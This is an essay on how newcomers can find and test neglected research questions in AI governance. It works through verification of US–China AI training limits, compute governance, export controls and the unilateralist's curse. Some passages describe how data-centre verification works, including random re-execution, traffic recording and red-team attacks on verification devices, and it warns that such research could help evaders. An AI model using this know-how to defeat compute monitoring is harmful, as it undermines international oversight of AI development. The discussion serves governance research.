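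A draft of a page or two gets better answers than a general question, because readers can point to the sentence that is wrong. It should give the question, why it matters, what the search found and what the writer plans to do. David, a non-expert, did this in public with his overview of December 2026. He asked for corrections, promised to send readers to anything better that experts wrote, and offered to take the post down if they told him it was harmful. Some drafts should stay private at first. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide people who want to evade it.

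If nobody replies, the writer can follow Critch's advice and ask one person by name, preferably with a single question.

### Is the verification of AI agreements still a gap?

In May 2025 Heim told the Washington meeting that he wanted more people to work on verification, and that he hoped to see the results at the same conference in a year or two. He pointed out that Cold War agreements had depended on verification. A good candidate to check is the international part of the problem, which is how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to a limit on AI training without learning its secrets.

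The workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a basic design. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips are doing. Devices attached to the equipment record evidence, for instance by copying network traffic, and a small, isolated group of computers checks the declarations against it. Neither country has to trust the other's chips. One way to check is to run a random sample of the declared jobs again and compare the results. If the inspectors repeat 1% of the jobs, and a cheat has to lie about n of them, the chance of catching at least one lie is

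1 − 0.99^n.

The chance of detection is 63% for 100 false declarations and 95% for 300. So inspectors could catch a large hidden training run while repeating very little of the work, as long as the cheater can't tamper with the evidence. But the method reveals nothing about a data centre its owner never declared.

IFP reported in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical AI verification. Cankaya counted about 40 participants at the workshop, including some from think tanks and companies, which suggests a similar order of magnitude. Fifty people would be less than 5% of the 1,100 whom the 2025 headcount found working on AI safety and governance.

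A search finds about a dozen organisations, but several mainly write reports or hold meetings. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two that are building things. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is piloting a system that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has an interest in presenting the field as promising, though it also says it would welcome many more teams.

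A single search found nine papers and reports on verification published between May 2025 and November 2026, though it will have missed some papers and all classified work. The four from 2025 were mostly about what verification could involve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveyed ways to check limits on training compute, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examined what chips themselves could report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* considered the politics as well as the technology. Several of the later papers address narrower problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, is about recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world.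 *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for lessons in past cooperation between the two countries.

Funding is now available, but little of it is for treaties. Longview Philanthropy planned to give out between $2 million and $10 million through its now-closed call on chip mechanisms, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* invited proposals for similar research. IFP puts the price of a full rack of advanced AI hardware at over $3 million, so even $10 million would buy only three, with little left for salaries. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), Lucid, a company with fifteen employees, closed a $13 million round in November 2026, more than Longview's maximum. Its investors are betting that customers will want proof of where an AI model ran, and building for those customers may or may not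 produce the tools that a treaty needs.

Dividing the subject into parts shows how unevenly people have spread themselves.

| Part of the problem | Work found, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking what a declared data centre does | Prototypes at Amodo and Lucid; several papers |
| Finding undeclared data centres | A paper on underwater sites; some proposals for intelligence agencies |
| Checking limits on AI research itself | One paper |
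| Terms that the US and China could accept | Shih and colleagues; a few essays |
| AI inside mobile weapons | Little; the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects severe political obstacles |
| Engineering teams in China | None |

The last row may be wrong, because a search in English would miss Chinese work and a military project would be secret. Cankaya reported that the workshop's participants knew of essentially no community in mainland China working on treaty verification. That is no longer quite true of policy research, since the paper by Shih and colleagues has Chinese co-authors.

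Verification as a whole is no longer a gap, because dozens of people work on it and funders know about it. It arguably wasn't one in 2025 either, since Amodo traces the field to a 2020 paper. But it is still badly neglected for something an international agreement could depend on. IFP found no organisation responsible for making the technology ready and proposed a consortium of government and industry to do it. According to David, the tools were still not ready to use in December 2026, so a treaty that paused AI training would probably have to rely on shutting down data centres.

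Some gaps in compute governance can be filled without an engineer. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that no technical expert had produced either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement would need similar judgements about how many data centres to inspect and how many false alarms to tolerate. A historian of arms control could start on those questions now, and would find far fewer people already working on them than an engineer would find building network devices.

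## How to test whether a gap is worth filling

A historian who could work out how many inspections an AI treaty needs would still have to decide whether the question is worth a year of work. Some questions are neglected for good reasons: nobody can answer them yet, another approach would work better, or an answer would do harm. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that neglect points to a promising problem only if its cause is unrelated to the problem's importance or difficulty. Problems neglected because they are tedious or fall between two university departments meet this condition. The cause should also guide a newcomer's choice of work. If compute was neglected because engineers and lawyers never met, introducing them might achieve more than writing another paper.

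### Can anyone answer it yet?

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that nobody researches teleportation, because the laws of physics might forbid it. Hardly any question in AI governance is that hopeless, but many depend on a tool, a dataset or a government decision that doesn't exist yet. A newcomer can test for this by describing a finished answer, listing everything it would require, and finding out which items are missing and whether anyone is producing them. For example, nobody can measure how well location checks on chips deter smugglers until some government requires the checks, but researchers need only a laboratory and some chips to find out how a smuggler might defeat one.

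A missing item isn't always a reason to wait. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that people trying to reduce risks to humanity's survival should prefer early work, all else being equal, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. Someone who waits until a question is ready to be worked on will therefore probably be one of many working on it. But early work helps only if it lasts. A record of who bought which chips will still be useful in ten years, while an inspection manual for this year's chips probably won't be.

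### Is there a better way to the same goal?

Suppose a newcomer wants to stop criminals from using AI to break into computers, and plans to study how a government could register everyone who owns more than 100 AI chips. The strongest rival plan might be to use AI to find and fix software flaws before criminals find them. The newcomer should estimate the chance that the rival plan works, and ask what the register would add if it did. If the rival plan has an 80% chance of working, and the register would be pointless if it worked, the register is worth a fifth of what it would be worth if there were no rival plan. Some work on the register may still be justified as insurance. Someone who works on the rival plan should check the comparison, since the newcomer will be tempted to describe that plan unfairly.

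Low funding can also be a misleading sign of a gap. Donny Feng, writing on an effective altruism forum, notes that a poorly funded area may have no project that could use more money well, while a well-funded one may badly need skilled people. A newcomer can ask people in the area what they would do with one more grant or one more colleague. If they have no good answer to either question, something other than money or staff is probably holding the area back.

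### Would the work do harm?

A question may be unanswered because everyone who thought of it decided that answering it would be dangerous. To an outsider, this restraint looks the same as inattention. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

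The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own fallible judgement of whether it would do good. If the step is harmful, most people may see that, but the most optimistic person decides. When each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

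If ten people each have a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The same formula gave the chance that at least one bystander would help, so a bigger group raises the chance of somebody making the mistake as well as the chance of somebody helping.

This model assumes that nobody is selfish and that people underestimate a project's value as often as they overestimate it. The curse resembles auctions, where the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the goods' value. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, where they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but one importer was enough to cause the damage. The curse also works in reverse when anyone can veto a plan, because the most pessimistic person decides.

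One of the three kinds of remedy Bostrom and colleagues offer is for people to share their facts and reasoning before anyone acts. This doesn't help when sharing the information is itself dangerous, and people may still disagree afterwards.

People can also correct their own estimates of a project's value. Someone about to act alone should ask what the project is likely to be worth if everyone else who could act has judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people when project values and the errors in people's estimates both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, they should act on any positive estimate. If two people could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1.

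The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, even if you still think the group is wrong. People can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they believe a majority would approve. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

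How much agreement to require depends on how many good projects one is willing to reject. Suppose ten people each independently approve a harmful project 10% of the time and a good one 60% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 7% | 98.8% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% | 63% |

Requiring three approvals prevents most of the harm while stopping almost none of the good projects, whereas a majority vote stops more than a third of them. So a researcher worried about publishing something could reasonably look for two other people who would also publish it. They should not be close colleagues, who may well make the same mistake.

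*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, have done much good. It argues that punishment, loyalty and lost funding already discourage dissent, so a general rule of conformity would only slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They noted, for example, that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though he would presumably have lost a vote among people with his security clearance. But they suspect that people remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. They add that scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential that the curse helped them, and that scientists today, who win prizes for originality, may not need that help.

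One commenter answered the objection with the advice to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which suits research well, since studying a question in private rarely hurts anyone. Before publishing, the researcher can try to name who could do harm with the answer, and what it would let them do that they can't do now. A study of how many inspectors a treaty needs would pass this check easily, but a working method for fooling the devices that record a data centre's traffic would fail it, so the researcher should first show the method to a few people who build those devices.

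### Is neglect worth looking for?

A gap that passes these tests may still be a worse choice than a subject many people already work on. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes donors who are well informed, share the same values, and always give where an extra dollar does the most good. They would move money until an extra dollar did equal good in every cause they funded, and give nothing to causes where even the first dollar would do less good. Under those conditions, a field would be small because it mattered less.

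With logarithmic returns, one more person adds an amount proportional to a field's importance divided by the number of people in it. That person would add the same amount to a field with an importance of 100 and 100 people as to a field with an importance of 10 and ten people. An outsider who thought the two fields equally important would wrongly expect to add ten times as much by joining the smaller one.

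Nobody distributes AI researchers this carefully, as the preference for fashionable genes and commercially useful safety research suggests. The post recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, such as caring less about the outcome. Monitoring of American developers fits this description. The officials who wrote the 2022 chip controls were mainly concerned with China, so their lack of interest in monitoring at home is weak evidence about its value.

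Another objection is that returns may rise before they fall. *A cause can be too neglected* describes being drawn to the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes because almost nobody worked on either, and later seeing drawbacks. Whoever starts on such a cause has to build knowledge from nothing, staff an organisation with beginners, and raise money for something donors have never heard of. Feng draws the returns as an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end. Feng thinks returns diminish from the outset mainly when each piece of work does good by itself, as with handing out bed nets against malaria.

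Suppose a new question takes six months to set up and then produces one unit of value a month. Someone who spends a year on it gets six units, but someone who divides the year among three such questions gets nothing. Someone who joins an established field and needs only one month to prepare gets eleven productive months, so the new question is the better choice if its productive months are worth about twice as much. That handicap is real but modest, since under logarithmic returns the tenth researcher adds a hundred times as much as the thousandth. Some of the setup also has to be done only once. Heim's dataset, for example, spared later researchers from building their own. *A cause can be too neglected* calls the argument about setup time minor and says the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh it.

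Feng goes further and argues that some crowded fields deserve more investment. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. More solar power encourages people to build storage and better grids, which makes the next panel more useful. But a donor's dollar may still achieve little there, since private investors may well have paid for the same panel anyway.

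Whether research has diminishing returns depends partly on what you count. A commenter on the post about marginal impact cited a finding that researchers are becoming less productive. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The post's author replied that a doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds roughly 58,000 times as many. Nobody has a comparable unit of output for AI governance, so it is hard to say which way of counting is right.

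Some problems also pay off only when somebody finishes them. *Against neglectedness* argues that every hour of work towards such a goal, such as eliminating an infectious disease, is equally valuable, whether early or late. That would be true if everyone knew how many hours the job would take. But Cotton-Barratt has argued that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected benefit often grows with the logarithm of the effort, even for a single problem. If a problem is as likely to take between 1 and 10 years of work as between 10 and 100, years 2 to 10 offer the same chance of success as years 11 to 100.

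Finding the neglected part of a plan can matter more when every part has to work. Shavit's scheme for inspecting AI training, for example, has three parts and fails if any of them does. Suppose two parts each have an 80% chance of working and the third, which few people study, has a 10% chance. The scheme then has a 6.4% chance of working. Raising one of the well-studied parts to 90% increases that to 7.2%, while raising the neglected part to 20% increases it to 12.8%.

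### The second team on a large problem

A second team on a large problem can do more good than the first team on a small one. Suppose solving one problem is worth 100, solving another is worth 10, and any team has a 30% chance of success. The first team on the large problem adds 30. A second team matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 100, or 21. The first team on the small problem adds 3.

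This assumes that the teams fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that the large problem has a 50% chance of being impossible, and that each team has a 60% chance of solving it if it is possible. The first team still succeeds 30% of the time, but its failure makes it more likely that the others will fail too.

| Team on the large problem | Added value, unrelated failures | Added value, problem may be impossible |
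|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 21 | 12 |
| Third | 14.7 | 4.8 |
| Fourth | 10.3 | 1.9 |

The small problem becomes the better choice from the eighth team onward if failures are unrelated, but from the fourth onward if the larger problem may be impossible. A second team may add almost nothing if it copies the first exactly, but it can reduce the overlap by trying a different method.

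The comparison also depends on the large problem being ten times as important. When the teams' failures are unrelated, the first team on a neglected problem does more good than the second team on the large one if the neglected problem is worth more than 70. So neglect is a good way to choose between problems of similar importance, but it is not a good reason to work on a trivial one.

### Compute governance as it looked in 2021

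By the middle of 2021, a newcomer could have applied all of these tests to compute. Part of the question was clearly answerable. Heim later told Wiblin and Harris that the concentration of the supply chain could change, but that compute is fundamentally measurable and excludable. Counting chips and identifying their owners needed no new technology, though making chips that could resist a determined owner did, and nobody could promise such chips. Data was the most obvious thing missing, and one person could start to collect it.

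Governing algorithms or data looked worse than governing compute, because anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. But compute governance would clearly become less effective over time. OpenAI had reported in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had been halving every 16 months. That is half as fast as Epoch AI's later estimate, so a newcomer in 2021 would have expected compute governance to stay effective for about twice as long as now seems likely. Some also claimed that ordinary processors, which are much harder to control, could train some networks several times faster than AI chips. But few developers had adopted the method, which was a good reason not to rely on it.

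CSET had already published the case for the export controls that worried Anderljung, so one more paper on monitoring large training runs was unlikely to do much further harm.

CSET was in effect the first team working on China's access to chips, and hardly anyone was working on monitoring developers in general. On the numbers above, a newcomer should have chosen monitoring unless it was worth less than about 70% as much as work on chip access. The 300 hours Heim spent would have been a reasonable bet even if compute governance had turned out to be bad policy, because finding that out early would also have been useful.

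### Does compute governance work?

By late 2026 there was more evidence relevant to the debate, though much of it concerns export controls rather than the monitoring Heim proposed.

The oldest objection to compute governance is still that algorithms are becoming more efficient. By Epoch AI's estimate, a small developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about six and a half years without buying more chips. Heim answered that the leader would also advance. If the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, the leader would by then be using about 10,000 times as much as today. Most people might prefer the better models, and governments could use them to defend against misuse of the weaker ones. He admitted that the doubling might not continue.

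The answer also assumes that a better model can stop the damage a worse one makes possible. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and fight hostile systems faster than people can follow. He found the prospect alarming. Heim thought defence might be more manual, and claimed only that compute governance gives people some years to prepare.

Smuggling is a more immediate weakness. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little was known about the smuggling. A single buyer with 140,000 chips could build a very large cluster, but the same chips would threaten the controls much less if they were spread across hundreds of firms. Unlike the critics, defenders of compute governance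 conclude that governments should track chips better.

Companies also found legal ways around the rules. To stay within the 2022 limits, Nvidia slowed data exchange in the chips it sold in China from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. Heim guessed in 2023 that this would make training a leading model only 10% to 30% more expensive, and he thought the penalty should be tenfold or more.

The effect of the export controls on Chinese chip production is harder to judge. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia. Critics say the controls have spurred the Chinese industry on, while defenders say the controls on chipmaking equipment have held it back. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without controls, and China was already subsidising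 its chipmakers before 2022. Heim had always been more confident about the limits on equipment than about the ban on chips. He said that stolen designs don't get a manufacturer very far, because ASML's own engineers have to keep its machines running.

He also expected the chip controls to become more effective each year. When the best chips double in speed, a buyer limited to old ones needs twice as many to keep up, and after four doublings, sixteen times as many. This reasoning weakened in January 2026, when the United States began to license some newer chips for China. Any success Chinese developers have from now on will therefore be poor evidence of what a strict ban would have achieved.

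In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized another use of compute, rules that apply when a model's training exceeds a fixed number of operations. She argued that such rules are short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Small models now often outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that the count leaves out. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using measures of risk that combine several factors.

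Heim already held a view close to this in 2023, when he told Wiblin that compute is "not self-sufficient" and that governments always need to combine it with other tools. A threshold can still be a simple way to decide which models to examine first. But it will miss dangerous systems that need little compute, such as some specialised biology models, and lowering it enough to catch them would also catch a great many harmless ones. Hooker's criticism is right about thresholds used alone, but it is a much weaker objection to a register of who owns the largest clusters.

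The fear of concentrated power applies to the more ambitious proposals. Wiblin raised the possibility that only an extremely trusted group would have physical custody of large numbers of chips, and Heim mentioned an international "compute bank" modelled on proposals for nuclear fuel. Whoever controlled the chips under either arrangement could decide who gets to build advanced AI. Defenders reply that the rules need to cover only the specialised chips in data centres, which Heim put at probably less than 1% of all chips. They can add that power is already concentrated, since by his estimate fewer than ten data centres could train the leading models of 2023.

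Neither reply removes the danger, because the 1% that a government would control is the part that matters most. The danger also varies a lot between proposals. Requiring companies to report large clusters gives officials information, while requiring a licence to train gives them a veto, which they could use to favour friends. Researchers could study how courts or legislatures might restrain officials with that power, a part of compute governance that few engineers will take up.

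### Trying the question for a month

A question can pass every test and still be a poor fit for the person who found it. *Against neglectedness* argues that a small number of people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so one should judge each pairing of person and cause rather than the cause alone. In reply, 80,000 Hours pointed out that its framework already allows personal fit to make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. If fit makes even a tenfold difference, a newcomer should find out early how well the question suits them.

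A short trial takes little time compared with a bad commitment. Suppose a researcher's present job produces one unit of value a month. A new question has a 20% chance of being sound and suiting the researcher, in which case it would produce five units a month. Otherwise it would produce nothing. Spending three years on it would produce 36 units on average, the same as staying in the present job. Suppose instead that the researcher first spends a month on a trial that produces nothing but correctly shows whether to pursue the question 80% of the time. Following the result would produce about 52 units on average over the three years, including the trial.

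The trial should include some of the hardest work, because reading about a subject is pleasant and proves little. Someone interested in how cloud companies check their customers could spend the first week trying to get three companies to talk, and the rest of the month writing ten pages on what they said or why they refused. An official who might use the answer and a specialist should read the draft. It is a good sign if the specialist finds mistakes that the writer can understand and correct. If the question takes a lot of groundwork, a month is too short to judge it by results, so the writer should look at whether the work got easier.

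A fellowship of a few months, such as GovAI's, tests more than a draft can, including whether the person works well with people from other fields. It also provides a mentor and introductions, which make it easier to start. Places are limited, so a rejection is only weak evidence of a poor fit.

Before starting, it helps to write down what would be a good reason to stop, because people find it hard to drop a project they have become attached to. One good reason is that the answer depends on data or a tool that nobody expects to have for years. Another is that the officials it is meant for say it wouldn't change their decision. If a stronger team has started on the question, a newcomer should stop unless that team is leaving out something important. If two well-informed people separately point to the same serious harm, the work should at least stay private while others look at it. Someone who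 has put off the central task for three months, while readily doing the tasks around it, should probably give the question to somebody else.
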